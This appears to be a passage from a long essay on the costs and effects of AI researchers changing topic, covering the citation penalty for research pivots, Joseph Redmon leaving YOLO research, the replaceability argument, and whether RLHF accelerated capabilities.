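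The gap between 7.4 and 2.2 per cent may partly reflect differences between people who pivot often and people who don't, for instance in how well they choose problems, so it isn't a personal forecast for a researcher thinking of moving. Hill and colleagues therefore also compared each researcher's papers with that researcher's other papers. Among papers from 2005 to 2010, a complete pivot was associated with a drop of 7.5 percentage points in the chance of a hit across all researchers, but only 4.1 points within each researcher's own work. Differences between people thus accounted for nearly half the apparent penalty in that sample. If the smaller figure applied to Ines, her policy paper's chance of becoming a hit would be about 2.4 points lower than her thesis chapter's.

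Individual results also vary widely around these averages. In the same sample, pivot size alone accounts for about half of one per cent of the variation in which papers become hits. Hits are rare, which makes them hard to predict from any factor, but many researchers who make a large change of topic will do better than others who keep theirs.

Some of the remaining penalty may come from papers that did not involve a change of direction. A co-authored paper counts towards every author's record, so a statistician who helps a friend in another department counts as having made a large pivot, perhaps on a project that took little of their time. Someone who moves for good no longer counts as pivoting after three years, because their papers are then compared only with their new work. It may well take them longer than three years to win readers.

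Young researchers also face the penalty. Across all researchers, Hill and colleagues found that it grew slightly with experience, by about a tenth of a percentage point for each year since a researcher's first publication. When they compared work within each researcher's own record, the estimated penalty shrank with experience. For a complete pivot, it was 5.0 points in the first three years of a career, 3.7 in years four to nine and 3.1 after that, though the margins of error were wide enough that the true figures could be equal.

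Even the estimate for beginners does not describe people like Ines. To keep productivity equal, these last comparisons include only authors who had published exactly five papers in the previous three years, and she has two. The study also leaves out anyone with fewer than five papers in total, so it would miss a student who changed topic, published little and left research. Changing topic may therefore set beginners back more than the study estimates.

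### Reputation or expertise

Researchers who move may lose readers because nobody in the new area knows them, or because they know less about the subject and write weaker papers. They can look for a well-known co-author to help with the first problem, but the second takes time to fix because they have to learn the subject.

Hill and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing papers that the same person published in the same journal. A journal's readers, and the author's standing with them, stay roughly the same from one paper to the next. If reputation explained the whole penalty, most of it should disappear in this comparison, but it fell by 26 per cent, from 4.1 to 3.1 percentage points.

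That 26 per cent is a doubtful measure of reputation's share. Comparing papers by the same person in journals of the same field did not reduce the penalty, although an author's reputation should have some effect across a field. The reduction may instead come from editors and reviewers, because weaker papers tend to end up in less prominent journals, and comparing papers within one journal removes part of that difference in quality. On the other hand, a broad journal has separate readerships for separate subjects, and an author can be well known to one and unknown to another.

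Other factors explained the penalty no better. Larger teams and teams with new co-authors had more impact, but within each kind of team, papers with larger pivots still had less. The same was true with and without grant support. Hill and colleagues also tested whether papers with large pivots have less impact because they combine subjects in unusual ways. Earlier research found that highly cited papers tend to draw mostly on familiar combinations of journals and add a few unusual ones, whereas papers with large pivots lack the familiar base. But controlling for both properties barely changed the penalty, which fell from 10.1 to 9.8 points in one test.

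Lack of expertise is therefore the most likely main cause, though the argument is by elimination, because the regressions don't measure what an author knew about the new subject. This favours a neighbouring topic for a researcher who has decided to leave a line of work, because more of their old knowledge still applies there. A neighbouring topic also suits anyone who wants to change colleagues' minds, because people who read the earlier papers are more likely to come across the new one.

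### When earlier findings prove unreliable

Researchers who change topic usually do so by choice, so it is hard to separate the effect of changing from the effect of whatever led them to change. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for cases in which outside events pushed researchers away from their topic. One such event is the retraction of a paper, usually for serious error or misconduct, which gives researchers who have been building on it a reason to work on something else. Of all the researchers in the study, these are the most similar to someone who loses faith in a line of work.

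The analysis covers 13,455 retracted papers and 164,988 researchers who had cited one of them before its retraction but had not written it. Of these researchers, 18,505 had cited the paper at least twice and so probably relied on it more. The comparison group had cited other papers from the same journal and year, and had published at a similar rate. After the retraction, pivot size among all those who had cited the retracted paper rose by 0.025 more than in the comparison group, and their chance of a hit fell by 0.4 percentage points. Among those who had cited it at least twice, the figures were 0.037 and 0.7 percentage points.

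These are very small movements. A change of broad field is associated with a rise of about 0.2 in pivot size, so even the repeat citers moved, on average, less than a fifth of that distance. The average may combine a few researchers who moved far with many who stayed put, and someone can cite a paper twice without it being central to their work. Still, these researchers had learned that something they relied on was unsound. An argument about long-run harm doesn't challenge the results themselves, so it would probably not move people further.

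Dividing the loss of impact by the change in pivot size gives an estimate of how much moving itself lowers impact. It implies that a complete pivot would lower the chance of a hit by 16 percentage points for all citers and 19 for repeat citers, far more than the 4.1 points from researchers' own records. But the calculation assumes that a retraction lowers a researcher's impact only by making them move. Readers may also have become wary of the whole area, which would lower the impact of researchers who stayed.

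A smaller test in psychology shows that this assumption can fail badly. In 2015 a large project reported that it had tried to repeat 100 psychology studies from 2008 and failed to replicate 64 of them. Hill and colleagues followed 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited those 64. Their pivot size rose by 0.014 relative to a comparison group, and their chance of a hit fell by 1.5 percentage points. The same division now implies that a complete pivot would lower the chance of a hit by 112 percentage points, which is impossible. Either the failed replications also reduced the researchers' impact in other ways, or the estimate is mostly noise, which its margin of error allows. In both tests, researchers who lost confidence in earlier findings moved slightly and had less impact afterwards, but neither test gives a believable estimate of how much the move itself reduced their impact.

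Researchers who leave a line of work after a retraction have less to give up than an AI researcher worried about harm, because the retraction lowers the value of that work for everyone. Capabilities results usually worry people because they work. Colleagues will go on citing them and companies will go on hiring the people who produce them, so a researcher who leaves gives up work that the field still rewards.

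### The price of a small change of topic

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, studied this using grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of biomedical research. The NIH normally lets scientists propose whatever they like within its broad mission. It also issues requests for applications, which set money aside for a chosen topic, often one on which it has few active grants. Scientists can ignore a request or adapt their work to it to try to win the money. By observing which requests scientists answer, Myers could infer how much funding makes up for a given change of topic.

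This requires a measure of how close each request is to each scientist's earlier work. Myers used the National Library of Medicine's method for finding related articles. It gives two texts a high score if they often share terms that are rare elsewhere, so two abstracts that both discuss dengue score higher than two that both mention cells. He then analysed about 20 million pairs of a scientist and a request, of which roughly one in 1,800 led to an application.

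A larger sum of money also attracts more rivals, which makes applying less worthwhile. Myers therefore predicted how many competitors an applicant should expect, based on the sums on offer and how close each scientist's work was to the request. He then estimated the effects of money and similarity with that number held constant. In his robustness checks, one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of similarity raised the chance of applying three to six times as much as one standard deviation of money. Scientists overwhelmingly applied for money to do something close to what they already did. The American Economic Association's summary of the article, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

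The central estimate is that scientists would need a fourfold increase in expected funding (the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it) to accept a project one standard deviation further from their previous work. Myers gives the example of a scientist whose last project tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. In the same species, a typical next project would test a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a project one standard deviation closer would test a dengue vaccine. The scientist would need the fourfold increase to choose the HIV-like virus over dengue, a change most outsiders would hardly notice.

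Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of a 2018 draft, which put the fourfold increase at an extra $1 million a year. The published article's abstract gives no dollar figure, so the fourfold figure is safer to use.

Several things could make scientists reluctant to change topic. Single pieces of biomedical laboratory equipment routinely cost more than $100,000 and may be useless for another subject. Specialised knowledge loses value, and people like the problems they have chosen. The estimate combines all of these and may also include some dislike of the particular topics on offer. NIH staff told Myers that they use requests to fill gaps, and scientists may have had good reasons to leave those gaps. He points out that Congress also influences the choice of topics, possibly towards ones that scientists find promising, which would bias the estimate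 the other way.

Myers also estimated how much research the grants produced, and concluded that targeted calls may more than make up for their extra cost because more productive scientists pursue them. But in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a blog post from the year before the article, Myers (2019) warned that changing the course of research over longer periods may take more funding than people expect.

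### Applying the figures to AI

Hill's measure is hard to use in AI because researchers present much of their best work at conferences, and publication databases treat each year's proceedings as a new journal. Suppose Ines's earlier papers cite only older volumes of NeurIPS and ICML and her chapter cites only newer ones. The systems journal is then the only overlap, the similarity drops to 4/49, and the pivot size of her chapter rises from 0.18 to 0.92 although her work hasn't changed. Hill and colleagues suggest that this problem helps explain why three small branches of computing, including distributed computing and computer hardware, do not show the usual penalty. The larger computer science fields do show it.

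Preprints can distort the measure in the opposite direction, because the database records a whole preprint series as one venue. Two AI papers that mostly cite unpublished preprints will look alike even if one is about faster training and the other about deception. For an AI researcher, the ranking of options is more reliable than the numbers. Safety work that draws on the same conferences is a small pivot, applying the same methods to medicine or ecology is a larger one, and moving to law or policy is larger still.

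Citations are also a poor measure of success for some of these moves. If Ines's paper on chip regulation persuaded one official to change a rule, it might do more good than anything else she wrote, even if no scholar cited it. Hill and colleagues also looked at whether patents cited the work and at the stock-market value of patents, but these measure commercial use and don't help in judging work intended to prevent something.

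The fourfold price from biomedicine probably overstates what it would take to move a worried AI researcher. The NIH applicants were mostly being asked to leave subjects they liked, whereas someone who thinks their subject is dangerous has already lost part of that attachment. The processors used to train a more capable model can also be used to test a safer one. But a researcher who leaves a frontier company will probably lose access to its processors, along with a salary that few grants could replace. A fellowship that pays a newcomer to learn safety research covers some of the cost of the move, but it doesn't replace the standing the person had in the old subject.

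Money may also do less for people with insecure jobs. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) asked a nationally representative sample of academic researchers how hypothetical grants would affect their plans. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not the others. People do not always do what they say in surveys, but the result makes sense. If Ines had an extra year of funding, she would still need a job at the end of it, and employers would judge her on what she had published by then.

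Newcomers might find it easier to move into a topic that suddenly matters to everyone, as COVID-19 did. Hill and colleagues found that larger pivots were associated with less prestigious journals in about 60 per cent of fields for COVID papers, compared with about 90 per cent for other papers from 2020. But many fields produced few COVID papers, which makes their individual results unreliable, and the penalty persisted across all COVID papers together. COVID papers also had 28 per cent more authors than was normal in their fields and more often brought together people who had not worked with each other before. AI safety may be becoming a similar topic, now that governments have promised LawZero hundreds of millions of dollars. Newcomers would then find more collaborators and jobs, though they would still have to learn the subject.

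The penalty also means something different to a researcher who believes that the old work does harm. If Ines thought her hit papers on cheaper training did some good, a hit after the largest kind of pivot would have to do more than three times as much good to justify the move, given hit rates of 7.4 and 2.2 per cent. If she thinks those papers do harm, she has no loss to make up, and any useful safety paper is a gain. The penalty does threaten her career and her influence over colleagues, but she could protect much of both by choosing the chapter on refusals, which the people who read her papers on cheaper training are likely to see.

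## Joseph Redmon stops working on object detection

A researcher who is willing to accept the drawbacks of changing topic may still doubt that it would do any good, because somebody else can continue the old work. Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a widely used program for finding objects in images, as a graduate student at the University of Washington. He gave up computer vision because of how armies and companies were using it, but other people have been improving YOLO ever since.

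### The detector and the warning

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and labels it, for instance as a person or a car. Many earlier detectors examined one candidate region of the image after another, which was slow. YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), which Redmon and his colleagues presented in 2016, passes the whole image through a neural network once. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) describes the third version. Given an image 320 pixels square, it makes 6,300 predictions at once. Each prediction consists of four numbers for the position and size of a box, a score for whether the box contains an object, and 80 scores for what the object might be. Processing the image took 22 milliseconds on one graphics card, or about 45 images a second, which is faster than the 25 or 30 frames a second of ordinary video. An operator can therefore track people and vehicles live,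 through many cameras or from a drone, without anyone watching the screens.

Redmon and his supervisor, Ali Farhadi, wrote the paper in a joking tone, but in its last section they ask, "What are we going to do with these detectors now that we have them?" They noted that many of the people doing this research worked at Google and Facebook, so, they wrote sarcastically, the technology was in good hands and nobody would use it to harvest personal information. They were just as sarcastic about the other big funder, the military, which they said had killed many people with new technology. They hoped that most users were doing harmless things such as counting zebras in a national park, but they held that researchers must at least consider the harm their work might be doing and look for ways to reduce it. In a footnote, they disclosed funding from Google and the US Office of Naval Research.

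The warning appeared in a technical paper, so it reached readers who would not have opened an essay on ethics. Import AI (2018), a newsletter on AI research, quoted the passage that April and commented that bad actors would also use such broadly useful systems. But the paper also gave everyone a faster detector and a link to the code, which people could use while ignoring the warning.

### The announcement

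In a 2018 TEDx talk, Redmon said he had been horrified to learn that the US Army was using his algorithms to help drones track targets, according to *Code No Evil*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. He also spoke about possibly lethal uses of his work in *Training Computers to See*, a 2019 episode of the podcast Raw Data.

Redmon announced his decision in February 2020, during a Twitter argument about a new NeurIPS conference rule that asked authors to discuss the wider effects of their work. Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) describes the exchange. Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto had asked for an example of a paper that someone should hold back because of its effects on society. Redmon replied that he had stopped his own research, though he enjoyed it, because the military applications and privacy concerns "became impossible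 to ignore". Grosse argued that predicting such effects takes expertise and that specialists should do it. Redmon called it a really bad argument to say that researchers needn't think about the effects of their work because this is hard and other people can do it.

*Code No Evil* reports that Redmon said computer vision as a whole has "almost no upside and enormous downside risk", whereas Synced connects the remark to face recognition. Synced's version fits better with his later return to computer vision.

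Redmon had probably stopped well before he said so. By February 2020 he was working in a programming-languages laboratory at the same university. He writes on his website that he left AI research after YOLOv3, which came out in April 2018, and he lists no papers between that year and late 2025. His object detection papers had won an award in 2016 and an honourable mention in 2017, so he was doing very well in the field when he left it.

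### YOLO without Redmon

Alexey Bochkovskiy, Chien-Yao Wang and Hong-Yuan Mark Liao released YOLOv4 on 23 April 2020, about two months after the announcement. By mid-June another developer had released a YOLOv5. Clark (2020), in *Import AI 201*, took this as a sign of how hard such a technology is to control. The series has continued, and the company Ultralytics released YOLO26 in January 2026 (*YOLO26*, 2026). The small version of YOLO26 scores 48.6 (*Ultralytics YOLO26*, 2026) on a standard accuracy measure on which YOLOv3 scored at most 33.0.

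Redmon was harder to replace than the two-month gap suggests. His own versions had appeared in 2016, 2017 and 2018, and the next one came two years later. If he had kept up that pace, a fourth version might have appeared in 2019, so his departure may have delayed the series by about a year. It would have delayed object detection as a whole by less, because other groups were improving rival detectors.

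He also left after making his most original contribution. In the YOLOv3 paper, he and Farhadi described their improvements as a bunch of small changes and said they had mostly taken good ideas from other people. Many engineers can make changes like these to a published program. And he could not withdraw the versions he had already released. *YOLO advances to its genesis*, a 2024 review of the series, lists a paper from the same year that builds on YOLOv2, one of Redmon and Farhadi's own versions, to track objects in surveillance video.

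### The replaceability argument

People often cite cases like this one to argue that stopping is pointless. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The harm comes from the finished technology, whoever builds it.
2. If I stop, somebody else will build it about as well and about as soon.
3. So my stopping would prevent little or no harm.
4. I should judge my choices by the difference they make to what happens.
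5. Stopping would cost me a good deal, and I might do some good by staying.
6. So I should carry on.

A critic can deny that a replacement would work as well and as quickly, or that only the difference between the two researchers matters. Even by this reasoning, the researcher may still do a little harm. If the technology might kill millions of people, a very small reduction in that danger could be worth more than a salary.

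A simple model shows how much depends on who is stopping. Let *C* be the harm a researcher's work would add over *T* years, after which newer technology makes it irrelevant. Let *u* be the share of the work that nobody else would supply, and *d* the number of years others would need to supply the rest. If the harm is spread evenly over time, then

harm avoided = *C* × *u* + *C* × (1 − *u*) × *d*/*T*.

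The first term is the work that never happens and the second is the work that happens late. The figures below are invented.

| | Ordinary engineer | Rare specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the work would add (*C*) | 10 | 100 |
| Share nobody else would supply (*u*) | 4% | 20% |
| Delay before others supply the rest (*d*) | 3 months | 1 year |
| Years until the work is irrelevant (*T*) | 10 | 10 |
| Avoided because work never happens | 0.4 | 20 |
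| Avoided because work happens late | 0.24 | 8 |
| Total harm avoided | 0.64 | 28 |

The specialist's work does ten times as much harm as the engineer's, but stopping it prevents more than forty times as much harm. Ines's position is close to the engineer's, because the company that offered her an internship would give her place to the next applicant. Redmon's may have been close to the specialist's in 2016, but by 2018 he had published the idea that everyone else was building on. A researcher prevents the most harm by stopping before publishing such an idea, but that is also when it is hardest to know what people will do with it.

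The delay term depends on the assumption that the harm ends on a fixed date. If a delayed technology does harm for as long as it would have without the delay, the delay only postpones the harm. Postponing it can still be valuable if governments use the time to pass a law or researchers use it to find a safeguard.

### Who takes the empty place

A common objection is that skilled researchers are not interchangeable. A company may have many applicants, but few of them can do a specialist's job, and those who can will take time to learn it. The objection implies that *u* and *d* are larger than people assume, which is often true of specialists and less often of engineers. Both numbers also rise when many people stop together, because a company that can easily replace one engineer may be unable to find two hundred replacements in the same limited pool.

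People who leave may also be handing their jobs to someone less careful. A commenter on LessWrong raised this in response to *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a post that urges staff to resign and supplies a resignation letter. The commenter put the chance that AI kills everyone at over 50 per cent but still advised staying, arguing that a replacement would probably be almost as good at capabilities research and care far less about the danger. The commenter also wanted worried staff to be in place on the day when many of them try to persuade their bosses to pause.

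The post's author then proposed a strike. One person replied that strikers would lose their jobs now, though a strike might achieve something in a year or two. The author thought press attention would protect expensive researchers from being fired. Another reader said it is often false to assume that staff already agree they should resign and are deceiving themselves. Bengio says he did deceive himself, but people who stay because they expect someone worse to replace them may be right.

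Researchers can use the model to decide when that judgement is good enough. In the example, the engineer adds only 0.64 units of harm by staying, so even a modest chance of helping bring about a pause could justify staying. The specialist adds 28 units and would need a much better chance.

Staying makes most sense where staff have a say in what their employer releases. Redmon had no such control over YOLO once the code was public, so his leaving probably did little to weaken restraint on its use. Some of his successors were also concerned about harm. *Gold-YOLO* (2023), which presents a later detector, mentions target recognition for drones and military reconnaissance as risks and promises every effort to prevent military use. The passage names no measures, and it is hard to think of one that would work for a program anyone can download.

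A public refusal might also make other people less willing to take over the work. Redmon said that nobody would develop face recognition if enough researchers thought about its risks. In a survey by Zhang and colleagues conducted just before he spoke, machine learning researchers were on average more than somewhat opposed to working on lethal autonomous weapons but only very weakly opposed to working on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies. An agency would therefore find replacements more easily for surveillance than for weapons. Someone can improve a general-purpose detector without accepting either kind of work, so a refusal like Redmon's has to persuade people who can truthfully say they aren't building weapons or surveillance tools.

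### Whether being replaceable is an excuse

Other critics accept that stopping may change nothing but deny that this settles the matter. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who turns down a job in chemical and biological warfare research because he opposes it. George knows the job will then go to a man who will pursue the research more zealously. If only outcomes count, George should take the job. Williams thought this leaves out the special responsibility each of us has for our own actions, as distinct from other people's. On this view, a researcher who helps build a targeting system is responsible for it even if a colleague would have built the same one.

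The weakness of this view is that George's refusal does not help the victims and may leave them worse off. The view is most convincing when the replacement would do the job about equally well, because refusing then harms nobody except perhaps the person who refuses. Redmon was in roughly that situation in 2018. According to *Code No Evil*, he said that he stopped because he saw the impact his work was having. That is a reason not to take part, and YOLOv4 does not refute it.

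### Back to computer vision, with satellite images

When Redmon made his announcement, some people suggested that he restrict himself to something like medical imaging, and he eventually did something similar. *OlmoEarth* (Herzog, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of models for analysing satellite images and lists Redmon among its equal contributors. He now works at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation. Farhadi, his former supervisor, was its chief executive when OlmoEarth was released. Most people who leave a field don't have a connection like that to help them return.

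OlmoEarth learns by predicting hidden parts of satellite images and maps from the parts it can see. Organisations then train it further for their own purposes. Global Mangrove Watch, which maps coastal forests, had a model that scored 95.3 per cent on a measure combining missed and false detections. A version of OlmoEarth trained on the organisation's data scored 98.1 per cent and can produce maps monthly instead of yearly.

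The replaceability argument applies to good work too. Herzog and colleagues compared OlmoEarth with twelve other models, so satellite analysis would have gone on without Redmon. In The AI Economy's *Ai2 Launches OlmoEarth, an Open AI Platform for Earth Monitoring*, Redmon says a comparable Google DeepMind model is closed, so users can't train it further, and that more organisations wanted Ai2's help than its staff had time for. If he is right, his team's main contribution is a tool that small organisations can adapt without Ai2's engineers.

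Changing the application reduces the possible harm without removing it. Each pixel in OlmoEarth's training images covers ten metres of ground, which is too coarse to show a person or a car. But Ai2's *OlmoEarth* (2025) lists vessel detection for fisheries enforcement among the uses, and navies also want to find ships. The licence restricts military, defence-related and extractive-industry use, which may deter a contractor who fears a lawsuit, but an army could ignore it. The training method is also public. Herzog and colleagues think it may be too simple for ordinary photographs, which would limit its use to makers of street surveillance, but people who analyse satellite images for armies could use it directly.

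A harmless-sounding purpose is a poor guide to who will benefit from research. *The Weaponization of Computer Vision* (Garcia and Katirai, 2026) describes a 2020 competition to reduce gender and skin-colour bias in face recognition, which its organisers presented as good for society. AnyVision, an Israeli surveillance company, funded the prizes. Garcia and Katirai report that its systems operate in the Occupied Palestinian Territory, where better accuracy on darker faces would make surveillance more effective. They also found that 44 per cent of 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main computer vision conferences between 2004 and 2024 had documented ties to military or surveillance work. Such ties don't show that a sponsor used any particular paper, but a researcher choosing a new application can check who is paying for it and who else could use the results.

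### Who followed Redmon

Redmon's decision attracted attention. Jeremy Howard, a well-known teacher of deep learning, tweeted that he had never seen anything quite like it, according to *Ethical Concerns with Computer Vision*, a student's blog post. Engineers went on using the program, and Redmon's reasons became part of the history they tell about it. Four years later, *Development and Validation of an Artificial Neural Network* (2024), a technical paper that uses YOLOv4, still explained that the series had changed hands because its earlier developers worried about military use and privacy.

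It is much harder to show that he changed what anyone worked on. None of these sources names a researcher who stopped because of him. Citations of the YOLOv3 paper don't help, because people cite it for the detector whether or not they care about its last section. The warning in *Gold-YOLO* resembles his, but by 2023 conferences had been asking authors for such passages for several years. Garcia and Katirai discuss the military use of object detection without mentioning him. Some students may have quietly chosen another subject after reading his tweets, but this evidence wouldn't show it.

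After his return, Redmon spoke in 2026 at a workshop on AI for peace at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, about what he had learned in the years after YOLOv3. On his website he writes that it is very important to have such discussions at a large machine learning conference and that he hopes for many more.

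## Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety method that raised capability

Joseph Redmon left the field because he objected to what other people did with his work. A researcher who would rather stay can move into safety research, but a safety result may also make AI systems more useful, and people may notice it mainly for that reason. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers who worried about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals helped develop it, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

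### Learning a goal from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, such as the score in a video game. But nobody has a formula for how well an egg is scrambled, and a robot trained on a crude formula may score highly without making edible eggs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues linked this difficulty to the concern that AI systems will have objectives that conflict with human values. They also wrote that overcoming it would greatly expand the possible impact of reinforcement learning, so they had a capabilities motive as well as a safety motive.

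Their method replaces the formula with human judgement, in a loop:

1. The system acts. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to score behaviour in a way that predicts the person's choices.
3. The system trains by reinforcement learning to get high scores from the reward model. Its new behaviour supplies new clips.

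If *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub> are the total scores of clips A and B, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

exp(*R*<sub>A</sub>) / (exp(*R*<sub>A</sub>) + exp(*R*<sub>B</sub>)).

For example, a score of 2 for A and 1 for B gives a 73 per cent chance that the person picks A. If people keep picking B, training raises B's score relative to A's. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

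The reward model scored nearly all of the system's behaviour, so people had to assess less than 1 per cent of it. Systems learned most of the simulated robot tasks and Atari games that Christiano and colleagues tried from at most five hours of human comparisons per task, without access to the true score. A simulated robot learned to backflip from about an hour of feedback. On a few tasks, human feedback worked better than the true score, perhaps because people gave credit for partial progress.

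### Why the method spread

Paul Christiano, who was then at OpenAI, later explained his reasons in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). Before 2017, he recalls, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements, so they took no interest in the harder problems that would come up once it worked, such as what to do when people can't tell whether an answer is good. He considered a first project with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling. They chose the more impressive demonstration because they wanted to change what their colleagues worked on.

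Five years later, OpenAI's alignment team applied the method to GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next piece of text on web pages. Such a model may respond to a question with more questions, because web pages often contain lists of them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team hired 40 contractors to write good answers to about 13,000 prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. The team called the resulting models InstructGPT.

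People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful, but it was not significantly less biased. It also did worse on some standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax", and they reduced it by mixing in some of the original training.

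Most of these gains were good for both safety and business. A model that follows instructions is easier to control and to sell, and a company that can satisfy customers with a model less than a hundredth of the size saves a lot of money. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in a similar way, had about 100 million monthly users two months after its release.

*An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026) describes the 2017 paper as a capability demonstration and the InstructGPT paper as the larger one that made the method mainstream. It says both papers changed the field's agenda through engineering. The 2012 LessWrong commenter hoped that researchers could shift the field by expressing their beliefs in their work. Christiano and his colleagues did shift it, but other researchers could adopt RLHF without sharing the beliefs behind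 it.

### Did RLHF do more harm than good?

Christiano still stands by the work. He argues that progress on difficult alignment problems is hard before anyone has implemented the basic solutions, and that more ambitious proposals use the same ingredients. In one, called debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He also thinks RLHF made little difference to the speed of AI progress. He says that imitating good examples works nearly as well, and that commercial developers would have adopted RLHF eventually. He guesses that his RLHF and language-model work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

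The sharpest criticism came in the LessWrong discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, where one critic argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic also held that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, with an effect comparable to $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. According to the critic, no other company focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system in the meantime except Anthropic, which the critic discounted because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. On this account, ChatGPT would have been worse or arrived later without the safety researchers.

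Christiano, by contrast, thinks a model trained only on good example dialogues would have caused nearly the same excitement, because ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and most people had not noticed how good language models already were. He thinks they would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also argued that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway. The critic replied that Schulman cared about safety too and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use.

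A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, seemed to offer a test when it became notorious for hostile replies. The critic cited another user's guess that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without RLHF, and concluded that the best alternative to RLHF gave a product nobody could sell. This is suggestive, but it depends on that guess, and a rushed launch could also explain the behaviour.

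The two came closer to agreement once they compared numbers. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic thought that money drawn in by ChatGPT would speed up the arrival of powerful AI three to five times as much as other AI money. Multiplying the two highest figures gives an effect of 20 weeks for ChatGPT as a whole, not just RLHF. All these numbers are guesses, and the critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition between companies much worse.

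Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, for good as well as ill. Suppose the work brought RLHF forward by *d* years, and that having it did an amount of good *b* and an amount of harm *h* in each of those years. Then

net effect = *d* × (*b* − *h*).

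If Schulman's team would soon have done the same, *d* is small and both the good and the harm shrink. Replaceability therefore affects how much the work mattered, but not whether it was good or bad. That depends on whether safety researchers gained more from having the method early than companies did. Christiano expects most useful safety work to happen on systems close to being dangerous, which supports his case if the method helps researchers study such systems. One commenter doubted that stronger AI would make alignment easier, since reckless people can use it too. Nobody has measured *b* or *h*, and Christiano is assessing his own career, so his estimate of a few days, though openly given as a wild guess, deserves some suspicion.

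### What highly cited papers promise

RLHF is one case. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied the field's priorities more broadly in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), using the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, over 3,500 sentences in all, and noted every quality that a sentence presented as desirable. Two people independently coded 40 per cent of the papers to check consistency.

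Performance appeared as a value in 96 per cent of the 100 papers, efficiency in 84 per cent and novelty in 77 per cent. Most papers (68 per cent) mentioned no need of society, 17 per cent mentioned one without explaining how the work would serve it, 11 per cent gave a partial explanation and 4 per cent a rigorous one. Only two papers mentioned possible harm, and only one of them discussed it. Over the same decade, the share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24 to 55 per cent, so more of this work came from employers who can profit directly from better performance.

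Birhane and colleagues did not code less cited papers for comparison, so their sample doesn't show that performance earned the citations. If nearly all machine learning papers promise better performance, the highly cited ones will too. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) uses software to find such values in abstracts, but leaves their relation to citations, funding and seniority for future work. The Birhane sample is also old. NeurIPS authors now fill in a checklist, reproduced in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), on whether they discuss both positive and negative effects on society. Papers in a current sample would probably mention harm more often, although authors can fill in the checklist without much concern about the answer.

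A safety paper can still offer some of the values found in the coding without making any system more capable. These include novelty and quantitative evidence, which appeared as a value in 85 per cent of the papers. But the paper can't claim performance, the most common value, without raising capability, unless readers accept better safety as a kind of performance.

### Do safety scores simply follow capability?

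Researchers usually measure performance with benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether higher scores on safety benchmarks reflect progress on safety. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and put every benchmark on the same scale. They then used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differed most. This sum, which served as each model's capability score, captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. For each safety benchmark, they ranked the models by capability and by safety score, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

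For *n* models without ties, this rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*D*<sub>i</sub>² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

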